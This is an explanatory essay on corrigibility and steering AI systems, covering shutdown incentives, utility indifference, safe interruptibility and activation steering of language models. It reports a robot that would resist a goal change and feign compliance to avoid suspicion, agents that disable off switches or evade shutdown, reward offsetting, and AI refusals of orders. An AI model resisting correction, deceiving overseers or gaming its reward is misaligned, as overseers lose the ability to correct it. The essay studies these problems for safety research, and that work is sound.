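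The two experiments test different parts of taking back control. The pilots had to notice a silent failure, while the drivers had to act after a sound alerted them. The pilot of an aircraft circling at a safe height may also have two minutes to respond, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels nearly 14 metres every second. Neither experiment shows how well people take back control from a secured rein, which lets the driver stop paying attention for longer than a loose rein does.

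Training can't easily make up for lost practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Goodrich, Schutte and Williams write in *Haptic-Multimodal Flight Control System Update* that automation in airliners reduced pilots' workload when it was already low but could increase it dramatically when it was high, because the automation handled routine flight and tended to disengage in unusual situations. Pilots also had to keep training for any task they might have to take over, however rarely it arose.

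A supervisor may have authority over a task without being ready to perform it. *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (Tummala and Hartmann, 2026) draws a related distinction between having authority over how a system senses its surroundings and carrying out the sensing. Someone operating a robot remotely chooses how it moves and so determines what feedback they both receive. A driver who only watches has much less influence over the feedback they receive, and they get no information through touch from a steering wheel they aren't holding.

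The loose rein keeps drivers ready by giving them something to do, but it leaves them less time for other tasks. Herzberger and colleagues' participants disliked the comparable level of automation. With more automation, a vehicle needs a safe response for when nobody takes over. Flemisch and colleagues wanted it to stop or otherwise stay out of danger if the operator gave no direction. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so under the H-mode it abandons the approach unless the pilot confirms the landing at a set height. If the pilot is incapacitated, the aircraft should declare an emergency and divert to a suitable airport.

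## What an agent needs in order to support a correction

To support a correction, an agent must be able to make the change, be willing to make it, and know which of the change's effects the controller wants. For example, an aircraft can abandon its approach when the pilot fails to confirm the landing because it can fly that manoeuvre, nothing in its program favours landing, and its designers decided in advance what an absent pilot would want.

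Ability is usually the easiest of these to check and supply. Grace's horse can't ride a bicycle however willing it is, but training or clearer instructions can often make a willing agent able to comply. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) cites a test in which three language models stopped evading a shutdown order once the order included instructions for complying.

Even stopping can take skill. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an AI that is ordered to shut down while it is putting up a building. Cutting off its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if it first takes down what it has built, parts of it have to keep running for hours or days.

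### The treadmill problem

When a rider urges a horse to go faster, the horse should replace the oxygen it uses, but it should not use a treadmill to cancel the extra distance. Both responses would counteract an effect of the rider's urging. Grace infers that a horse could know which effects to counteract in general only if it knew the rider's larger goals, and she looks for a simpler rule that might work instead.

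She first suggests that people want the effects on an agent's relation to larger things and want the agent to cancel the effects inside itself. This works for the gallop because the distance to London is a relation to something larger, while blood oxygen is internal. It fails for someone who travels to improve their health. They want the internal effect and want to cancel one of the external effects, because they still want to receive their letters.

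Grace also suggests that the purpose of a process that turns inputs into outputs is to produce the outputs. This rule fits a horse, which turns oxygen into miles for a rider who wants the miles, but not a garbage burner, whose owner wants to get rid of the garbage and would rather not have the smoke. She suspects that both rules, where they work, depend on how our world happens to be arranged.

Horses manage without either rule. Their breathing speeds up with their legs, they have no urge to find a treadmill, and Grace points out that riders practically always want the travel and never want to use up oxygen. A vet who runs a horse on a treadmill to test its heart does want the exertion without the distance, but the horse doesn't need to know this because the vet provides the treadmill. A fixed assumption about what people want is good enough as long as somebody else handles the exceptions.

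Feedback loops explain why the assumption usually holds. A horse counteracts changes in whatever it regulates, and it regulates its blood oxygen but not its distance from London. But a horse that hates to leave its stable does regulate something like its distance from home, so whenever the rider's attention lapses, it turns back and cancels the effect the rider wanted.

### A robot that puts the vase back

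Designers of AI systems meet the treadmill problem when they try to discourage side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

total reward = r − β·d(s, s′)

Here *r* is the task reward, *s* is the current state of the world, *s*′ is a baseline state, *d* measures the distance between the two states, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The robot receives this total at every step.

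In one of the team's simulations, a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end. The robot gets 50 points for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose that an untouched vase breaks at step 5, and that the robot can take it off at step 1. If the robot then puts it straight back, the vase breaks at step 7. Suppose also that the penalty is one point for every step at which the vase is whole in one state and broken in the other.

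The team compares three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was at the start. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the robot had never acted. The stepwise baseline is the world as it would be if the robot had done nothing instead of its latest action. In this example, the stepwise baseline penalizes each action immediately for all the later steps that the action changes.

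| Baseline | Leave the vase alone | Take it off and keep it off | Take it off, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −16 | 50 | 36 |
| Inaction | 0 | 34 | 48 |
| Stepwise | 0 | 34 | 20 |

The inaction baseline counts an intact vase as a side effect because the vase would have broken without the robot. The robot therefore does best by taking the vase off the conveyor belt, collecting its 50 points and putting the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour offsetting.

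The starting-state baseline gives the right answer here, but it also penalises changes that the robot should leave alone. For example, the vase could instead be a plate of sushi that a customer will eat at step 5, with no reward for moving it. The robot would then lose 16 points by leaving the plate alone and none by taking it, so it would take the customer's food. In the team's simulations with this baseline, the robot interfered in this way under two of the three ways of measuring *d*.

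The stepwise baseline avoids both mistakes. It penalizes the robot 16 points for rescuing the vase and another 14 for putting it back, so the robot never gains by putting it back. All the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested with this baseline did well on the vase task. With the inaction baseline, five of the eight they tested clearly led to offsetting. Those that counted only irreversible changes did not, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so leaves the robot nothing to offset.

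Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by the same group (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), presented a case that the stepwise baseline gets wrong. A robot has to open a door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized when it opens the door. After that, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. The inaction baseline does give it a reason to close the door, and so to undo its own earlier action.

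Undoing an effect is a mistake if the effect was part of the task, but appropriate if it wasn't. Krakovna and colleagues therefore returned to the inaction baseline, which compares the world with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing from the start, and proposed that the reward should identify the effects that belong to the task. In the vase example, the robot could get 2.5 points for each step the vase spends off the belt. Under the inaction baseline, keeping the vase off then earns 50 − 16 = 34 points, and putting it back earns 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

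This doesn't free the controller from conveying what an adjustment is for, but it makes the job smaller, because there are far fewer wanted effects than unwanted ones. It also leaves open what counts as doing nothing. The 2018 paper mentions a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If side effects are measured against that crash, coffee spilled over the seats doesn't count as one. Grace's definition has the same weakness, since it also depends on how the system would otherwise behave.

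An agent that doesn't know which effects its controller wants can still choose the option that is easiest to undo. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, imagine an agent that finds a refrigerator door open and can't tell whether somebody left it open on purpose. It closes the door, because the owner can warm the food later but can't reverse spoilage, and then reports what it did.

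### Why a fixed goal resists correction

An agent may know exactly what its controller wants and still not cooperate. In another of the 2018 simulations, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. Some penalties meant to make the agent careful led it to disable the switch, because being switched off would have reduced the number of states it could still reach.

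Soares and colleagues give a general reason to expect an agent that maximises a fixed goal to resist correction. Suppose that a robot's only goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible, and it expects to deliver 1,000 more. Its programmers realise that they should have built a street cleaner and prepare to change its goal. The robot judges this change by the goal it has now, and a street cleaner delivers no parcels. Any plan that prevents the change is therefore worth carrying out if it reduces the robot's deliveries by fewer than 1,000. This holds even if the robot understands what its programmers intended, because its goal concerns only parcels. It might even sweep streets for a while to avoid suspicion.

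An agent can resist a change to its goal only if it can predict the change and act on that prediction. A thermostat doesn't resist when someone turns its dial, because it can't sense the dial or predict what turning it will do.

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite such incentives. They ask at least four things of it:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
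2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it, including in any new agents it creates.

They think penalties for deception or for blocking the off switch would not be enough. The agent would still have a reason to deceive, so it would search for methods the penalties didn't cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

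Thorstad doubts that an agent's reasons to resist being stopped are as strong as they look. An agent may have many goals, and if one is to respect what people want, operating against their wishes would frustrate that goal. He compares this to his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but prefers to drop it when told to. An agent can likewise prefer to keep operating but prefer to stop when asked. The request is also evidence of a problem, since people who urgently ask a machine to stop have probably seen something wrong.

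Whether an agent supports a correction depends on what it takes the request to be evidence about. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that is uncertain of the details of its goal but sure that the goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might find that opiates produce the most satisfaction and drug everybody. If people object, it learns that they are dissatisfied, but it would still resist being turned off, because that would end the drugging. It can use people's objections to learn how to meet the goal as its programmers defined it, but not to discover that the definition is wrong.

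Thorstad's example of the dog shows that an agent can defer to a request without already wanting to stop. It doesn't show that agents will do so by default, and dogs that drop things on command have usually had some training. But his narrower claim seems right. The parcel robot resists because its goal includes nothing about its programmers' wishes, and anyone who predicts that a real system will resist has to argue that its goals also leave those wishes out.

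### Making the agent indifferent

If an agent loses by being shut down, one remedy is to compensate it. An agent that expects too little compensation still has a reason to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, while one that expects too much has a reason to press the button itself or to misbehave until somebody else presses it.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, worked out how to set the compensation exactly. He imagined someone guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. If the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as not being blown up, it would have no reason to go after the detonator. Soares and colleagues applied a version of this to a shutdown button. Let U_N be the agent's normal goal, U_S a goal that rewards shutting down, and *a* the agent's action before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The agent then maximises

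- U_N if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a) if somebody does

where f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

E[ ] stands for the expected value. If an action would lead the agent to expect 80 from its normal goal and 5 from shutting down, then *f* is 75 and the agent expects 80 whether or not the button is pressed. It therefore won't give up any value to make a press more or less likely. Once somebody has pressed the button, *f* is a constant that no later action can change, so the agent does best by shutting down. Because *f* depends on the action, the compensation also changes with the agent's prospects. If the compensation were fixed, an agent that had just won a lottery would gain a new reason to stay switched on.

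The formula can give an agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown, as Soares and colleagues show with a coin toss. Suppose the agent's normal goal is worth 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected value is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press would be 10. The formula gives the agent the same value if the button is pressed, so building the arm is worth 10. The agent acts as though arranging its shutdown after bad luck could prevent the bad luck. An agent that couldn't reach its button might threaten to do damage after a disappointment so that somebody else would press it.

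The other known failure is that the agent doesn't care whether the machines it builds will stop. Suppose it writes control software for construction machinery, and an extra minute's work would make the machinery respond to the shutdown button. The agent won't do that work, because it behaves exactly like an agent with the normal goal that is certain nobody will press the button, and so has no reason to make the button work.

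*Human Control* (2023) addresses both faults by changing what the agent calculates. The agent considers what would happen if someone set the shutdown instruction from outside, instead of what it could infer from the instruction it observes. An outside decision to leave the button alone carries no information about the coin, so the arm is worth no more than watching. The agent also gives separate weight to how well it would shut down if told to, so it has a reason to build machines that stop. The proof assumes that a safe way of shutting down exists, and that the agent's indifference leaves people well enough informed to know when to ask for it. The second assumption is a large one, because an indifferent agent has no motive to keep people informed.

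### Learners that interruptions don't bias

Utility indifference applies to an agent that already has a goal and plans how to reach it. An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid correction without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing a box in from outside. It rains during half of the outdoor jobs, and someone then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. An outdoor job therefore earns an average reward of 0.5, less than sorting does, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owners consider the outdoor work more important.

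Orseau and Armstrong propose that an interruption should temporarily replace the robot's own choice of action, as if the robot had decided to stop. They call a learner safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it still comes to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both add the immediate reward *r* to the discounted value Q of what comes next:

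- Q-learning: r + γ·(value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: r + γ·(value of the next action actually taken)

Suppose that the best next action is worth 10, the operator forces an action worth 0 half the time, and we ignore *r* and the discount γ. Q-learning's estimate of the next step's value stays at 10, but Sarsa's drifts towards 5. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. They state that Sarsa is not, but that a simple change makes it safely interruptible.

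The proof requires the robot to keep exploring every possibility, so interruptions can't succeed every time while it learns, though their probability of success can approach certainty in the long run. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds that the result depends on overriding the agent's action and does not cover an interruption that only holds the agent in place.

Later work found that the difference between the two methods was less clear-cut than it first appeared. Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about the best behaviour while following another, and Sarsa is "on-policy". *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that this distinction doesn't predict which learners adapt to having their actions changed, since one extension of Sarsa behaves like Q-learning. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes another version of Sarsa that ignores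 an interruption's effect on its current action but anticipates the effect on later ones, and so tries to disable the off switch.

A safely interruptible learner learns nothing from being corrected, so it isn't exactly willing to accept correction. The warehouse robot will keep going out into the rain, and somebody will have to fetch it every time. Its owners need it to behave this way if they want outdoor work to continue unaffected. A rider usually wants the horse to learn from a correction, often so that the next one is unnecessary.

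### Corrigibility as the only goal, or the first

Indifference stops an agent from resisting correction but gives it no reason to help. Potham and Harms propose an agent whose only goal is to make a designated person, its "principal", better able to understand, direct and change it. It would keep itself running only to serve that goal, so it would have no reason to resist an order to shut down. They also suggest that corrigibility might reinforce itself, because a slightly flawed agent that wants its principal to be able to fix it would help the principal find the flaw.

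Potham and Harms propose a research programme and do not report results. They plan to train language models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters and test whether the models remain corrigible as they get larger. The self-reinforcing effect is a hypothesis, and it depends on the agent starting with roughly the right idea of what it means to empower someone. For example, an agent that mistook its principal's approval for the principal's control might try to keep the principal contented instead of informed.

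*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks an agent's ordinary task below a small set of safety values. It proves that such an agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of a game in which a person may switch it off and neither side sees the whole situation. The guarantee is weaker for agents that create other agents and act over longer periods. If the agent has learned each value to within a small average error and plans nearly perfectly, the probability that it violates any of the safety conditions stays below a limit. But the average error can be small even when the error is large in rare situations, which emergencies usually are.

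*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes a more modular approach by converting a given goal into a corrigible version of it. The transformed goal meets the requirements for an agent's own shutdown button, and an extension covers other agents that the agent creates. The paper contrasts this with an earlier result, the off-switch game, in which an AI accepts shutdown because it is trying to serve a person and is unsure what they want. That result applies only if the AI already cares about what the person wants.

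Safety of this kind can also make an agent less useful. Thorstad examines work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who train agents to have no preference about how long they operate. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button that extends the run and collect 100. An agent that is neutral about length chooses each option half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score from Cullen and colleagues, because they compare it only with the best possible performance in a run of the same length. They acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thorstad objects that nobody should accept this loss of usefulness without better evidence that agents would otherwise resist shutdown. How much that evidence matters depends on the task, since an agent that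 never has a good reason to prolong its work loses nothing by being neutral.

### Justified refusal

An agent sometimes serves its controller best by disobeying. A guide dog learns to walk on at the command "forward", but to stay put if a car is coming. Trainers call this refusal intelligent disobedience. The dog, which can see the car when the handler can't, opposes the handler's adjustment but supports its purpose. To do this, it needs the knowledge that the horse in the treadmill problem lacks.

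A guide dog that can refuse commands will sometimes refuse wrongly. Suppose that one "forward" command in 1,000 would take the handler into traffic, and that the dog refuses nine in ten of these but also refuses 5% of safe crossings. Over 10,000 crossings, the handler avoids nine accidents and waits unnecessarily about 500 times, a trade-off most people would accept.

If an AI that may refuse to shut down had the same error rates, then out of 10,000 shutdown orders it would prevent nine mistaken shutdowns and keep running about 500 times when its operators were right to stop it. A wrongful refusal to cross a road delays the handler by a minute, and the handler can give the command again. An AI that wrongly keeps running may do far more harm, and it can leave its operators unable to try again.

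The four requirements of Soares and colleagues reflect this difference. They concern attempts to alter the agent or turn it off, so an agent could decline a task and remain corrigible if it let its programmers retrain it afterwards. Potham and Harms are stricter. They class it as a failure of corrigibility when the principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and the agent refuses, offering accurate history instead. They say the same of an agent that is told to throw away all the food in a pantry and gives the unexpired tins to a food bank. In their view, spoken orders are part of the principal's power to correct the agent, and a single refusal reduces that power.

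They would prevent abuse by other means, including certified principals, audits, legal liability and technical limits that hold whatever the principal orders. Human institutions can supply the first three, though probably too late to stop a particular pamphlet. A technical limit could work in time, but an agent with such a limit built in will in practice refuse some orders, so corrigibility is no longer its only goal.

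Allowing refusals also makes faults harder to detect. A handler can hardly tell whether a dog has stopped for a car or for a dropped sandwich. An AI that resists a change of goal could likewise claim to be protecting people from a mistake, and the parcel robot would have good reason to claim this. A controller can reduce this problem by accepting only refusals that the agent announces and explains. This rule would allow an agent to decline to write the pamphlet, but not to quietly give away the tins.

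A rule that an agent may refuse to act but never refuse to stop would settle most of these cases. It fails where stopping is dangerous, as it may be for the AI with the heavy machinery. Thorstad allows for this by tying the duty to shut down to particular circumstances, but somebody then has to judge whether those circumstances hold. If a handler tells the dog to sit halfway across a road, the dog should probably keep walking to the kerb. A handler who wants this has to let the dog disobey "sit" as well as "forward", and has to rely on its judgement of where the road ends.

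## Steering language models without damaging their abilities

A handler has to rely on a guide dog's judgement partly because nobody can directly change what the dog is trying to do. Researchers who have an AI model's files can read and edit every number in it, so in principle they could give the model a new goal without changing its skills.

### Retargeting a search

John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposed steering a model in three steps. The first is to find the model's internal concept for the desired target, such as what its user intends. The second is to find the process inside the model that searches for ways to reach a goal. The third is to rewire that process to aim at the chosen concept. This would leave the rest of the system to work towards the new target, much like changing a thermostat's reference value.

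The plan assumes that the model's concepts match human ones closely enough to use, and that the model plans with a general search process that accepts different goals. Wentworth also thought researchers might have to write the target in the model's internal language if they couldn't find it ready-made, and might have to repeat the retargeting throughout training. Somebody would still have to choose the right target, and he thought a slightly wrong one would be disastrous in a superintelligent system.

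Commenters doubted that a model's skill separates neatly from its goal. One cited Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised shortcuts for judging who is winning. If you told it to collect as many pawns as possible, it could still search, but the shortcuts and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide whatever the destination. He also pointed out that people take on very varied tasks, and described someone whose job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

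Both sides seem right about their own examples. The more an agent's ability was specific to its old goal, the less of that ability survives a change of goal.

### A maze network with a movable destination

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried something similar on a small scale. They studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the corner. Three distances, all measured from the cheese, predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

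About halfway through the network, its internal state consists of 32,768 numbers, called activations, arranged in 128 grids of 16 × 16. In 11 of the grids, high values marked the position of the cheese. To check that the network used these grids, the team replaced their values with values from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

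The team then set a single activation in one grid to 5.5, a large positive value, at the point matching a chosen square. The network often went to that part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. It still found its own way around the walls, so the researchers had to supply only the destination.

They scored each target square by the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to it, which made long and short paths comparable. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one activation and 0.695 when they edited one in each of the 11 grids. These scores are closer to a probability per move than to a success rate. If each move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the network would follow the whole path only 0.647¹⁰ ≈ 1.3% of the time, although it might still reach the target by a less direct route.

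The edit worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. The network sometimes ignored the edited location, as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Moving the cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network probably had other ways of tracking cheese that the team hadn't found.

The edit also may not have changed the network's goal. The grids record where the cheese is, so a false value there may have left the network still seeking cheese, but in the wrong place. In a related experiment, Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese. This made the network seek cheese less, often as if it could no longer perceive the cheese. Adding the same difference did not make it seek cheese more.

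### Three ways to steer a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A controller can influence it by changing the text it reads, its weights (the numbers it learns in training), or its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs).

| Method | What the controller changes | What stays the same | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The instructions in the text | Weights and the way the model processes text | Delete the instructions |
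| Further training | The weights | The user's text | Go back to the earlier weights |
| Activation steering | Internal states while the model writes | Weights and the user's text | Set the strength to zero |

Fine-tuning usually means training a model further on examples of the behaviour you want. LoRA, a version that needs less computing power, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

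Activation steering adds a vector, which is a list of numbers, to the model's internal state:

h′ = h + c·v

Here *h* is the state at one layer of the model, *v* is a vector associated with a trait, and *c* is the strength. To find *v*, researchers commonly run the model on examples with and without the trait, then subtract the average state without it from the average state with it. Suppose a state had only two numbers, and the average was (4, 1) for formal answers and (2, 2) for informal ones. Then *v* would be (2, −1), and steering a state of (3, 3) with a strength of 1 would change it to (5, 2). Real states are much larger, with 4,096 numbers each in Llama 2 7B, a model with about 7 billion weights.

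When a user prompts a model to answer formally, the model determines which words to change. The simplest kind of steering instead adds the same vector at every token, even where formality doesn't matter.

### Turning up the strength

In the two-number example, a strength of 5 would move the state to (13, −2), far from either average. The rest of the model has learned to process states that ordinary text produces, so it may handle such an unusual state badly.

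*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes results from Panickssery and colleagues. Steering at strengths of +1 and −1 lowered the model's score by only a couple of percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but large strengths made its writing worse.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 on 50 behaviours, using a model with 8 billion weights. The intended trait grew stronger up to a low to moderate strength, then weakened. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at high strengths. A controller who raises the strength *c* past the trait's peak therefore gets less of the trait, because the model no longer writes well enough to express it.

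The success of steering also depended on the type of behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can amplify a disposition but is less effective at supplying knowledge that isn't already active. The model imitated these people fairly well when prompted, so it probably had the knowledge but steering didn't activate it.

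Steering can also damage knowledge unrelated to the trait. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) asked two Llama models to answer 171 MMLU questions in 14 styles, such as humorous or concise. They compared prompting with Auto Steer, a commercial tool that sets the steering vector and strength automatically. Another AI model scored the answers for style and coherence out of 5.

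| Model and method | Intended style | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no style requested | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64% |
| 8B, prompting | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46% |
| 70B, no style requested | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86% |
| 70B, prompting | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73% |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested style than prompting did, but accuracy was 20 percentage points lower for the smaller model and about 13 points lower for the larger one. When it steered the smaller model to be educational and accessible, accuracy fell to 24.7%, about the same as guessing randomly among four options. Some of these errors may be formatting errors, since the team marked answers without the required tag as wrong.

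Steering doesn't always do this much damage. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that two models of about the same size kept almost all their MMLU accuracy when steered towards different personality traits. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that steering only selected attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, generally reduced the loss of ability. When steering towards harmful personas, however, other methods sometimes did less damage to knowledge and instruction-following.

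One precaution is to set a minimum standard for coherence before choosing how strongly to steer. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a search for the strength that gives the most of a trait while keeping average coherence at 75 or above. The researchers tested five questions at each setting, which may be enough to catch garbled text but would probably miss a moderate loss of arithmetic skill.

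### A budget for lost ability

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) made the precaution stricter. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion weights towards and away from seven behaviours, for 56 cases in all. For each case, he chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping the estimated loss on three tests of knowledge and common sense within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. He then tested that strength, unchanged, on new questions. It passed only if it changed the behaviour and again stayed within the same limit.

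| Allowed loss | Cases with any steering, out of 56 | Cases that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

When the allowed loss was 1 point, the best permitted steering strength was zero in 32 cases. This may partly reflect caution, because Raj used the worst plausible loss given the number of questions, not the average loss. Raising the limit to 3 points made far more steering usable, but raising it further to 5 added little.

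The budget protected only the abilities that Raj measured when choosing the strength. A car's safety filter has the same weakness if it has rules about walls but none about cyclists. Settings chosen under the 3-point budget reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 10 points on average. He used only 64 problems, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average is large enough to concern anyone who needs the model to do mathematics.

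Multiple-choice results also didn't always carry over to written answers. Steering changed sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, in the intended direction in both formats. But steering the model either towards or away from hallucination, or making things up, raised the average hallucination score in written answers from 1.86 to about 2.08 out of 4. A controller who relied on the multiple-choice test might have tried to make the model more accurate and made it hallucinate more.

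Even so, on the multiple-choice tests the vectors moved the intended behaviour by an average of 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Strengths are hard to compare across vectors because the same value of *c* gives a larger push with a longer vector. Raj therefore also reports the size of the push relative to the model's usual internal state.

### Prompting against steering

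Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the three kinds of control on 500 concepts, using two of Google's Gemma 2 models. An AI judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for relevance to the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which is pulled down by the weakest of the three:

score = 3/(1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

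An answer that scores 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2 overall, and an answer with a zero on any of the three gets zero overall. This stops a method from earning a high score by filling every answer with the concept and ignoring the question.

On average, prompting scored 0.89, the best training method scored 0.74, and the best steering method, which learned its vector from examples, scored 0.54. Subtracting one average state from another scored 0.24. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's states into many separate features, scored 0.17. Increasing the strength reduced relevance with every steering method.

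Sparse autoencoders may have scored poorly partly because of how the team selected and labelled the features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose features using labelled examples and came close to the LoRA score on the same benchmark. This only partly rebuts the poor result, because LoRA itself scored below prompting in AxBench.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods and added measures of knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and safety. Some newer steering methods beat prompting on AxBench's overall score. But in both models tested, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the team's best prompts without also doing more damage across the wider set of side effects combined.

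Some of their results for the smaller model show the trade-off. Each figure is the change from the unsteered model, on the same scale of 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tailored by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA training | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR steering | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
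| Subtracting average states | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Prompting also has side effects, which can be large if the prompt is badly written. The fixed template produced less of the concept than the tailored prompt and lost nearly three times as much relevance. Steering can still be worth its side effects when someone wants a very strong effect. A-PSR gave the largest gain in the table, with little loss of fluency. Unlike a fixed vector, it varies its strength from token to token according to the model's internal state.

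Yang and colleagues suggest that prompts work well because they use the model's existing ability to follow instructions. This fits Grace's account of support, since the model reworks its own lower-level choices to suit the request. It would also explain why a prompt can't help much with a model that follows instructions poorly. In AxBench, the average prompting score was about 0.7 with the smaller Gemma model and nearly 1.1 with the larger one.

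The team also asked the questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish instead of English. Most methods still produced the concept, but 11 of the 13 methods the team compared on the smaller model lost more relevance than they did in English. For the method that subtracts average states, the loss of fluency more than doubled, to 0.58. An engineer who chose a strength on English text would therefore have to test it again before using it in another language.

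### Changes in other behaviours

Steering one behaviour in a language model can also change others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours one at a time in three language models and measured the effect of each on 67 behaviours, which an AI judge scored from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant link, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007.

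A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. For example, vectors that increased initiative tended to increase the depth of explanation and reduce brevity. Some of these side effects look more like support than damage, because a model that takes more initiative usually has more to explain. The loss of brevity is a problem only if the controller also wanted short answers.

Two traits don't always affect each other in the same way. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A controller therefore can't predict side effects just from the similarity between two vectors, which is the same in both directions. Such measures explained at most 23% of the variation. Ong and colleagues instead estimated how a vector's effect would pass through the later layers. Without steering the model,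 they correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68% to 78% of cases.

Steering a language model can cause unintended changes that affect its safety, often for the worse. *SteeringSafety* (2025) examined 990 effects of steering on behaviours that the researchers didn't mean to change. Of these, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful effects made up 60% of those that weren't zero, but 84.3% of the total when the benchmark squared each effect to give larger ones more weight. The harmful effects therefore tended to be larger as well as more common.

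### Steering during training

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, apply activation steering to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated process starts from a plain-language description of a trait, generates contrasting responses and takes the difference between the model's average activations for each kind of response. Developers can use the resulting vector to monitor, increase or suppress the trait.

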